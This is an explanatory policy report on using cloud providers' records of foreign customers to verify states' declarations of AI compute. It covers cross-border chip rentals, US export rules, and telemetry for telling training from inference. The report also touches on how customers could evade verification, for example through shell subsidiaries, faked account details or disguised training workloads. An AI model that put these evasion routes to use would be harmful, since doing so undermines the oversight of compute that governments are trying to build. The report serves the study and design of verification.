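# Cloud providers' reports on foreign customers as a check on what states declare about AI compute

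## What is to be checked, and against what?

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. The largest models need thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Several researchers have therefore concluded that states wanting to limit AI development by agreement could start by telling one another how much of this capacity they have. A state declaration is a government's formal statement of this kind, which someone would then have to check. It covers the AI compute on the government's territory or the compute that its companies and institutions use.

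Most thinking about how to check states' declarations has focused on inspectors, satellites and monitoring devices. Cloud providers' records are another source of evidence. Many organisations rent their AI compute rather than buy it, sometimes from a foreign firm and in a foreign country, and the provider records who the customer is, how many chips it rents, in which building and for what dates. An authority that received these records could compare them with states' declarations and look for undeclared capacity. Since 2024 the US government has proposed or adopted several rules that require providers to identify or report foreign customers, but it wrote them for cybersecurity and export control, not to verify an international agreement.

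### The hardware and the parties to a rental

An accelerator is a chip specialised for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Operators install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings or parts of buildings that mainly house computer systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide but think that only a small fraction hold AI chips.

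A compute provider is a firm that gives customers remote use of accelerators it owns or operates. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. A customer can buy a finished service from them, or it can buy infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting raw computing capacity and running its own software on it. IaaS matters here because a customer can use it to train its own model. The provider has to know how many machines the customer is renting and for how long, but it doesn't have to know what they are calculating.

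The simplest way to count AI compute is to count chips. Since a data centre may hold several generations of chips, analysts often convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. US export law uses total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers in those operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and a data centre's TPP is the sum over its chips. These units all measure a stock of computing capacity, whereas the calculation somebody has actually done is a flow, counted in operations, that also depends on how long the chips ran and how busy they were.

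In an invented example, a US compute provider operates a data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s, and a Chinese firm rents 4,000 of them for six months. Malaysia is the host state, because the data centre is on its territory. The United States is the provider state, because its law governs the provider. China is the customer state, where the renting entity or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the customer's chain of ownership, so if the Chinese firm signed the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, the ultimate parent would still be in China. The provider might not trace this ownership unless required to. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a firm to establish who its customers are and who owns them. A provider report is a statement from the provider to an authority of which foreign customers rented how much capacity, where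 and when.

The rental in this example is large enough to matter. An H100 peaks at just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and six months is about 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. If the firm gets 40% of peak performance out of its 4,000 chips, the total comes to 4,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup>, or around 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the training of the most powerful systems of that time at approximately 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers have since moved on to bigger runs, but an agreement with a threshold anywhere near the 2024 frontier would still need to cover this one tenant.

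### What a state would declare

These proposals take nuclear verification as their precedent. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and international inspectors measure it. An appendix applies this method to chips. Under a hypothetical agreement, which Baker says is "not a policy suggestion", each state would notify an international organisation of the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each of its cutting-edge AI chips. It would do the same for the machines that make such chips, and would keep the list up to date. Data-centre chips could be kept only in data centres or in production, storage or disposal facilities, apart from a limited time in transit between them. Inspectors would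 pick identifiers at random from the list and ask the operator to produce the chips.

Wasil and colleagues assume a similar list. They describe ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs, including one in which inspectors match chip identifiers against a declared inventory. Two others use records kept for other purposes. Customs records could show a surge in GPU imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. Financial institutions could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and payments to chip makers. Both methods track chip sales, but the Chinese firm in the example has neither imported nor bought any chips. A bank might conceivably notice the firm's rental payments, but Wasil and colleagues do not propose that banks look for these.

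Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report the location of every data centre that houses AI chips, count the chips and maintain a registry. The operators themselves would register the chips they own and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and a change of owner would require a new entry. This comes quite close to a provider report, but the registry would not record who rents the chips. In the example, it would correctly list 10,000 chips in Malaysia as belonging to a US company, without any mention of China. This omission fits the proposal's purpose, since Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating compute in a few places makes verification easier mainly because of where the chips are, regardless of who owns or uses them. They point to cloud computing as a way to give many people access to chips concentrated in this way.

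When the goal is to show that a data centre is not running a prohibited training run, the check is on how its chips are used. The operator would keep a record of what the chips have been doing, let a verifier test that record, and then argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole framework on this kind of accounting. Each party declares its uses of large-scale AI compute, where "large-scale" means an amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. (The rental in Malaysia would qualify.) The verifier has to establish that the declared uses produced the models and outputs that the party claims and that these comply with the rules. It also has to establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in the spare hours of a known data centre or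 in a hidden one. The paper proposes six layers of evidence: security features on the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

None of the four proposals makes compute providers' customer records a main check, probably because of the opponent they are designed to counter. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, assume a state that may spend billions of dollars on subverting verification, and a customer database seems a weak check against such a state.

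Still, the nuclear record gives some reason to want evidence beyond the declaration. Inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, according to Baker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities in four states, and in three of them its leads came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Commercial paperwork has helped too. Syria told the agency that some suspect material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed its end use as acid filtration. The discrepancy gave inspectors a specific question to put to Syria, though it did not prove that a weapons programme existed. A specific question of this kind is roughly the most one should hope for from a provider report.

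### Chips on the territory and compute in use

The proposals differ on something more basic than the method of checking. A declaration can be an inventory of the chips on a state's territory, whoever owns or rents them. Or it can cover the compute that the state's own entities use, wherever the chips happen to be. For a country whose companies use only domestic data centres, and whose data centres serve only domestic companies, the two come to much the same. Cross-border rental pulls them apart. If all three states in the example declared honestly, the Malaysian data centre would enter their declarations like this:

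| State | Inventory of chips on its territory | Compute its entities use |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia (host) | 10,000 H100s | Whatever Malaysian customers rent of the other 6,000 |
| China (customer) | None | 4,000 H100s for six months |
| United States (provider) | None | Whatever the provider keeps for itself, or US customers rent, of the other 6,000 |

The same 4,000 chips appear in Malaysia's inventory and in China's use, so adding the two columns together would count them twice. Neither column can replace the other. Inspectors can verify an inventory by counting the chips in a building, but a correct count doesn't show who has been training what. A declaration of use directly covers what an agreement on AI development would presumably limit, but there may be nothing inside China for an inspector to examine.

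Baker's 2023 scheme and the registry in Scher and Thiergart are inventories. Baker and colleagues have parties declare use, but it is less clear whose use. The party that has to prove its compliance may be a government, which could constrain the private companies within its territory. On that reading, Malaysia would answer for the Chinese firm's training run. But the paper also treats chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, which would suit a declaration that follows the user across borders. Negotiators would have to specify whether the provider or the customer controls a rented cluster. A provider report is useful under either reading, since the provider knows both how many chips it has on site and who is renting them.

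### Mirror reporting

In mirror reporting, both sides of a transaction report it separately so that somebody can compare the two reports. The UN Register of Conventional Arms has allowed this for weapons since the early 1990s, because governments are asked to report both their exports and their imports of tanks, warships and other major arms. If one government reports delivering 50 tanks to another, which reports receiving 30, then one of them has made an error, they define a delivery differently, or somebody is hiding 20 tanks. The comparison cannot establish which, but it does show where to ask. A cross-border rental of chips also has two sides. The provider can report renting 4,000 chips to a Chinese firm, China can declare what its firms use abroad, and Malaysia's inventory provides a third figure to compare with both. The parallel is imperfect because both reports of an arms transfer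 come from governments, whereas one of the reports on a rental comes from a private firm that answers to a government with interests of its own.

### What states have agreed so far

No international agreement in force appears to require states to declare their AI compute, in either sense. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require states to report chips.

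The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have not announced anything of the sort either. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 ended "without a formal AI agreement" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). That night the White House published a list of outcomes that included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers that term to AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would notify the other about. China's state news agency reported the same two items (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

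The November talks did not go further on this point. Beforehand, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans for the dialogue, under which the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, which says Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government had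 explained how that would work when Udinmwen (2026) reported on it a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. None of these public accounts mentions a compute declaration, which would be a standing record of what each side has or uses, whereas an alert channel carries news of particular events.

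## Why does renting compute abroad escape a state's declaration?

A rental moves no hardware into the customer's country. In the Malaysian example, the 10,000 H100s reach Malaysia as an ordinary import, the US provider installs them, and Malaysia adds them to its inventory. Engineers in China then upload their code and data over the internet, train a model for six months and download the result. China could therefore declare its inventory honestly and still leave out a training run of about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

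Malaysia may not be able to supply the missing information. In a large data centre, one firm often leases out space, power and cooling, another installs its servers there, and customers rent those servers remotely. The host government deals mainly with the firm leasing out the space and may never hear of the customers. Outside analysts have the same trouble. The research group Epoch AI used satellite and drone images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to study a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the campus at 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 megawatts but lists the owner of the chips as unknown, and the customers renting them would be even harder to identify.

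### Missed altogether, or counted twice

How a rental shows up in the declarations depends on the definitions that the two states use. For the 4,000 chips in the example there are four possibilities:

| Malaysia declares | China declares | Where the 4,000 chips appear |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip on its territory | Only chips on its territory | Once, under Malaysia |
| Only chips that its own firms use | Only chips on its territory | Nowhere |
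| Every chip on its territory | Chips at home, plus those its firms rent abroad | Twice |
| Only chips that its own firms use | Chips at home, plus those its firms rent abroad | Once, under China |

The second row is the worst outcome for a verifier, and it is also the one both states would prefer if the agreement caps how much compute each may have. Malaysia would not want chips rented to a foreign customer to count against its allowance, and China would have little reason to declare chips outside its borders.

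Let T be the number of chips on a state's territory, F the number of those that foreigners use, and A the number of chips abroad that the state's own entities use. So its entities can use T − F + A chips in total. Each chip rented across a border counts in one state's F and another state's A, so F and A cancel when summed over all states. The world total is therefore correct if every state declares T or every state declares T − F + A. If every state declares T + A, the total is too high by the number of chips rented across borders, and if every state declares T − F, it is too low by the same number.

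*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese firms have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Around 1.8 million of these are in China, and the firms use the other million remotely. By this estimate, an inventory of only the chips on Chinese territory would leave out 36% of the total. Adding ChinaTalk's total to honest inventories from Malaysia and Indonesia would count many of the same chips twice.

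Declarations can also miss rentals because of timing. If states declare once a year, on 1 January, a rental from February to July falls between two declarations under any of these definitions. This matters less for the big contracts. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

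### The US position that a rental is not an export

US export law generally covers Nvidia's advanced chips even after they leave the country, but for years BIS did not treat remote use as an export. In October 2008 a company asked how the export rules applied to providing computing capacity over a network. BIS (2009) replied the following January that the service itself fell outside the rules, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. It still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and Treasury sanctions applied separately.

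In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied its reasoning from 2009 and concluded that letting customers use software on a server without downloading it was not an export of software either. Both opinions were replies to particular letters. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that BIS never intended them as a comprehensive set of rules for the cloud.

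They became much more important in October 2022, when BIS began to restrict sales of high-end GPUs to China. A Chinese firm could no longer import such a chip, but it could usually still use one remotely. Tan argues that BIS could have limited this by attaching conditions to the licences for chips going to foreign data centres, but chose not to. BIS had fewer ways to limit remote access to data centres inside the United States, since selling a chip to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign. An interim rule of November 2026 narrowed the 2009 position but did not entirely reverse it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

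Export records can show how many chips a data centre operator in Malaysia received, but not who rents them, because the operator's customers are not parties to the shipment. The investor Stephen Wu, in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), gives the example of GPUs that sit in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

Even the destination of AI hardware can be hard to tell from sales and trade records. Nvidia bills about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, yet over 99% of the hardware behind those bills goes elsewhere, according to an August 2026 article from the Chinese business magazine Caijing (Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, roughly "The risks of Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute are rising"). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China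 reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. China records where a server was made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships the server first. Nanos, Patel and Sherman think smuggled AI chips also make up a meaningful part of the gap. A rental would not appear in either country's figures.

Tan suggests that leaving the cloud unregulated gave the US government a way to see what Chinese companies were doing. BIS does not seem to have made much use of any such visibility. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the agency was only starting to map how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. ChinaTalk asked all four major US cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

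### Chinese firms' rentals up to late 2026

Renting compute abroad is not new. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, described Google and Microsoft offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States, according to TweakTown's *US rules allows Chinese firms to buy, rent NVIDIA AI GPUs*, which relays a report by The Information.

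Some more recent reports give a number of chips. Tan cites two such deals. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a third, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report on a fourth. All four deals involve Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The table below converts them all to H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's rate for the B200, about 2.5 per chip.

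| Customer | Host state | Provider | Chips in use or planned | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | Not given | 2,300 Blackwells | 6,000 | Tan |
| Tencent | Japan | A Japanese cloud firm | 15,000 B200s | 38,000 | Tan |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | The Online Citizen |
| Tencent | Indonesia | Nscale (UK) | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | AIAIAI.FYI |

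Together they come to roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Even the smallest is worth inspecting. On the assumptions of the Malaysian example, INF Tech's chips could do about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months, more than Wasil and colleagues' figure for the most powerful systems of 2024. Tan thinks the chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, which may be true for the largest runs of 2026.

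Most of these rentals appear to have been lawful. Tan (May 2026) calls such arrangements perfectly legal, even when the data centre is in the United States. The Caijing article on Wallstreetcn lists three exceptions: a company on a US blacklist rents controlled chips without a licence, a customer hides its real owner behind a shell company, or somebody ships the chips on to China. One contested case involves Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up that makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand, and presented this as a way around the export controls. Remote use alone would not have broken the rules as BIS then read them. By November Moonshot was reportedly also seeking Nvidia chips through European neoclouds, smaller providers that specialise in AI compute (Hess, 2026).

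People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese firms now train their models abroad and run them for users at home. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names Alibaba and ByteDance among the firms training in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2025) explains that training can be done far from users because nobody is waiting for an answer, so developers can look for cheap power and land. Distance probably doesn't prevent large-scale training on a single cluster, because the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the data centre, and only the engineers' commands, the training data and the finished model have to travel. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use their remote compute for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. Latency would be a serious obstacle if a firm tried to spread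 one run over several countries.

### Estimates of the total

Two estimates are meant to cover the whole market. ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from a range for each uncertain quantity. The inputs are the possible sizes of clusters built for Chinese firms abroad, guesses about US, European and other Asian data centres based on tender documents and similar reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The biggest variable is ByteDance and Oracle's cluster in Johor.

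*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from reports of known rentals. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out compute, and what US frontier labs use. After some smaller adjustments, about 9 million remain. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound. The upper bound estimates all the compute for rent to anyone, and it is so high mostly because providers publish so little about their customers.

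ChinaTalk's total for China has some independent support from a companion article by Nick Corvino, who worked from the demand side without having seen the first result and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This supports the total but not the figure for rentals, because the two totals would still agree if Chinese firms rented 200,000 fewer H100-equivalents and smuggled 200,000 more. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a median of 660,000 for smuggled chips, against about 450,000 in ChinaTalk's calculation. The difference matters to a verifier because smuggled chips are at least in China, where an inspector could look for them.

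The DayOne campus in Johor also shows the uncertainty. If Chinese firms rented all of it, that site alone would equal more than half of ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access.

Figures in megawatts are easier to find, but they usually describe the capacity of buildings, not who rents it. Contracted data centre capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2,300, according to Caijing. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3,000 megawatts under construction in Malaysia, site by site. Both figures include capacity for customers from any country. The figures that SemiAnalysis published on 4 December 2026 cover only chips that physically entered China. Nanos and colleagues write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there, and they find at least $11 billion worth in trade statistics for 2026. They explicitly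 exclude chips that Malaysian firms buy and rent out remotely.

All these estimates may soon be out of date. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad because they feared new US restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad* (2026) pointed out that the story came from Reuters and rests on three unnamed people. Supply was also tightening. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues add that by December some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips.

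### Rentals in other directions

Research has focused on Chinese customers because of export controls, but firms from other countries create the same counting problem. If a European or Indian start-up trains its model on servers in Virginia, only the United States would declare that compute. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much compute is used this way.

US developers rent abroad too. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* reports that OpenAI is taking capacity there, so a Malaysian inventory would combine chips that serve Chinese and American AI companies. The effect could be larger in the United Arab Emirates. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes a US–UAE deal that would give the Emirati company G42 a quota of 500,000 top-tier Nvidia chips a year, with 80% going to US companies. A territorial inventory would then count as Emirati up to 400,000 additional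 chips every year that American firms control.

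## What do cloud providers know about their customers?

The cloud companies that would not answer ChinaTalk could probably work out how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. Compute providers keep records for billing customers, running their machines and catching fraud. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) listed such records, based on conversations with providers and the privacy policies of six of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave. They conclude that providers already hold enough information to estimate how much compute a customer uses. Providers could probably also tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one (inference), without looking at anyone's code or data. Finding out which company ultimately owns the customer is harder, and providers have less commercial reason to try.

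### Who the customer is

The contract and the customer's account contain a name, a billing address, email addresses and phone numbers, and sometimes a government identity document. The provider needs these to bill the customer and, if necessary, sue. It also logs when users connect, from which IP addresses, on what kind of device and in which language, partly to detect fraud and break-ins. Customers supply or control most of this information, and Heim and colleagues warn that much of it can be faked.

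A customer could probably give false details more easily when opening a small account with a credit card than when renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which would cost about $43 million at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that customers usually have to request so many chips in advance and negotiate with a sales team. The provider may already run something like an identity check on such orders, if only to make sure it gets paid.

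Payment details include card or bank account numbers and tax identifiers, which the provider keeps to collect payment and meet financial record-keeping requirements. They are harder to fake than an address because a bank has normally checked the account holder too, but they identify the payer, who may not be the user. If the Chinese firm in the Malaysian example rents through its Singapore subsidiary, the provider will see a Singaporean contract and payments from a Singaporean bank. Logins from China might be the only sign that the Chinese firm is involved.

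Information about a customer's owners would be decisive, but it is the weakest of these records. Heim and colleagues' list of routine records covers customer organisations and the people in them but does not mention owners. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of risky clients, and Heim and colleagues think providers may have to do the same when a well-funded customer is hiding its identity.

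All these records concern the customer as a company, so they reveal nothing of its models or data.

### What the customer rents

The provider has to know the type and number of chips a customer ordered before it can set them up. It then counts chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours the customer has them, because it charges by the chip-hour. Heim and colleagues judge it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify either record. The customer also has good reason to check the invoice, so an overstatement would probably not last long, though an understatement that suited both sides could last longer. An invoice doesn't show a customer's content, or even whether the chips did any work, since a customer pays for a reserved cluster even when it is idle.

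The provider also knows where the chips are, because it has to maintain them, and its management software tracks which machines each customer is using. The customer may see only the name of a region that covers several buildings. A large training cluster rented by one customer will usually be at a single site. The location record is as reliable as the provider's inventory. It links the customer to the state that hosts the chips but doesn't show what the customer uses them for.

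Telemetry, meaning automatic readings from the equipment, reveals more than the invoice. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, sometimes to charge for it. Many also measure the traffic between servers and the power that the servers draw, mainly to spot faults. Traffic between two servers suggests that they are working on the same job, so the provider may be able to tell whether a customer is using 10,000 chips for one job or for a thousand small ones. These readings are less dependable than the invoice because a customer can change them by rewriting its software, though this usually makes the software less efficient. Even without such changes, power is an imprecise measure of computation because it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

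Ordinary telemetry contains no code or data, but very detailed readings can reveal some of it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites experiments in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's architecture and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A provider report would need only much coarser figures, such as monthly totals.

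Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data except with permission, to keep the system running, or when the law requires it. Some also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates the customer's work even from the provider's own administrators. *SoK* (Eisoldt, 2025) examined what the leading cloud companies sell under that name and found that all of them keep control of critical parts of the software that the customer has to trust. Even with confidential computing, then, the customer relies partly on the provider's promise not to look, which may not reassure a foreign government.

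### From chip-hours to operations

If an agreement limits training runs by the number of operations, somebody has to convert the invoice. For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, the sums are:

- Chip-hours = 10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 21.6 million
- Operations = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. The H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the rental comes to about 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at full utilisation and about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the 40% assumed in the Malaysian example.

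The first figure is a ceiling on the number of 16-bit operations the customer can have done, whatever software it ran and whatever it told the provider. But an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Scher and Thiergart note that Inflection AI has used an 8-bit format to train a large model. A verifier who doesn't know which format the customer used should therefore put the ceiling at about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

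The second figure is a rough estimate, because the 40% is an assumption. Heim and colleagues call this kind of calculation a theoretical compute budget. If the provider can measure how busy the chips were, it can use that figure instead, which gives what they call an empirical budget. But even a perfect measurement would cover everything the customer ran, including failed experiments. Egan and Heim say that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run itself. On that basis, 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would correspond to a final run of between 0.8 and 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The customer may also have trained no model and used the chips to run a chatbot for the 90 days.

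So a verifier can use the invoice to rule out a training run above the ceiling, but not to establish that a smaller one took place. This is a reason to have states and providers report chip-hours wherever possible and leave the conversion to the verifier. Two honest parties could easily disagree about utilisation by a factor of two, but they should mostly agree about the invoice.

### Four roles for providers, and a know-your-customer scheme

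Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers in AI regulation:

- **Securing.** The provider protects customers' models from theft, with guards, firmware updates and firewalls. Heim and colleagues think present measures are probably good enough against opportunistic attackers, provided that customers do their part, but not against hackers backed by a state.
- **Record keeping.** The provider collects and retains information about who its customers are and what they rent.
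- **Verifying.** The provider actively checks who a customer is, what type of work it is running and how much compute that work takes.
- **Enforcing.** The provider cuts off customers who break the rules. This is easy to do for a whole account. Blocking one particular model is not currently possible unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data.

A provider report mainly needs the record keeping. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate step, since a provider can keep records for years and release them only when the law requires it. Verification would make a report more informative but demands more of the provider. Heim and colleagues also worry about cases where the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, since both would then gain from a false report. They suggest remedies including outside scrutiny, spot checks and whistleblower schemes.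 A provider renting to an unrelated foreign firm has less to gain from covering for it, but would still not want to lose a large customer.

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a more detailed plan for record keeping and identity checks. Their know-your-customer scheme would require US cloud companies to verify their customers only above a threshold, set as a total number of operations. They suggested starting at about the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, then reviewing the figure regularly.

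The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours to operations and keep a running total, with warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider would end its access. With a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, counted at peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would set off the first warning on the sixth day and the second on the tenth, and would reach the threshold on the twelfth. In practice the provider would expect this from the customer's order. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or clearly enough to qualify.

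For the checks, they suggest that the provider collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors, board members and tax number. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, a banking term for the individuals who exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25% of it. For each owner, it would record a name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number, and then check the information against government registries. The customer would describe in general terms what it wants the compute for, and the provider would look into any firms the customer sublets it to.

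This list would fill most of the gap in ownership records, but it would identify beneficial owners, who are people, while a check on state declarations needs the customer's ultimate parent company. A provider that traced ownership up to a person would normally find the ultimate parent along the way, so it would only have to record that company.

A bigger difference is what reaches the government. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers keep the records and report only "high-risk" customers, such as companies that are on a US blacklist, have strong links to a country of concern or have unclear funding. An ordinary French or Indian customer would pass the checks, and its records would stay with the provider. That makes sense for export control, but a verifier comparing records with declarations would need records on every large foreign customer, including those nobody suspects.

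The threshold would also catch more firms now than it would have in 2023, when Egan and Heim thought it would capture only a handful of models. Outside analysts estimate that GPT-4's training took around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a total that even INF Tech's chips in Indonesia could exceed in under four months. This would help a verifier, who wants to see rentals of that size, but it weakens the argument that the scheme would burden only a few very large companies.

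### Telling training from inference

A verifier may also want to know what the rented chips were used for, since an agreement could restrict training but not inference. The customer's order is one clue. Heim and colleagues reasoned in 2024 that a customer who orders tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. But large inference services also need many chips.

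The timing of the work gives better clues. Training repeats the same cycle. The chips run examples through the model (the forward pass), work backwards to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations), and then update the weights. In a large run, the chips also have to exchange results and wait for one another, so their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, about once a second.

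Inference needs only the forward pass, and its timing depends on when users send requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs shifting rapidly between reading prompts (which takes a lot of computation), generating answers (which takes less power), and idling. By contrast, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists steady use of the chips at peak throughput and particular patterns of communication between them among the signs of large-scale training. Some of these measurements could come from network switches as well as from the chips.

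Some simpler measures are less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a high, steady power draw could come from AI training, but equally from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the number format a workload uses reliably shows whether it is training or inference.

The best evidence Heim and colleagues had on accuracy came from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre. Classifiers trained on it could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cautioned that researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

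Several papers from 2026 test more directly whether training can be distinguished from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. Disguised training is harder to detect, and accuracy fell as low as 43% on the most difficult unfamiliar cases.

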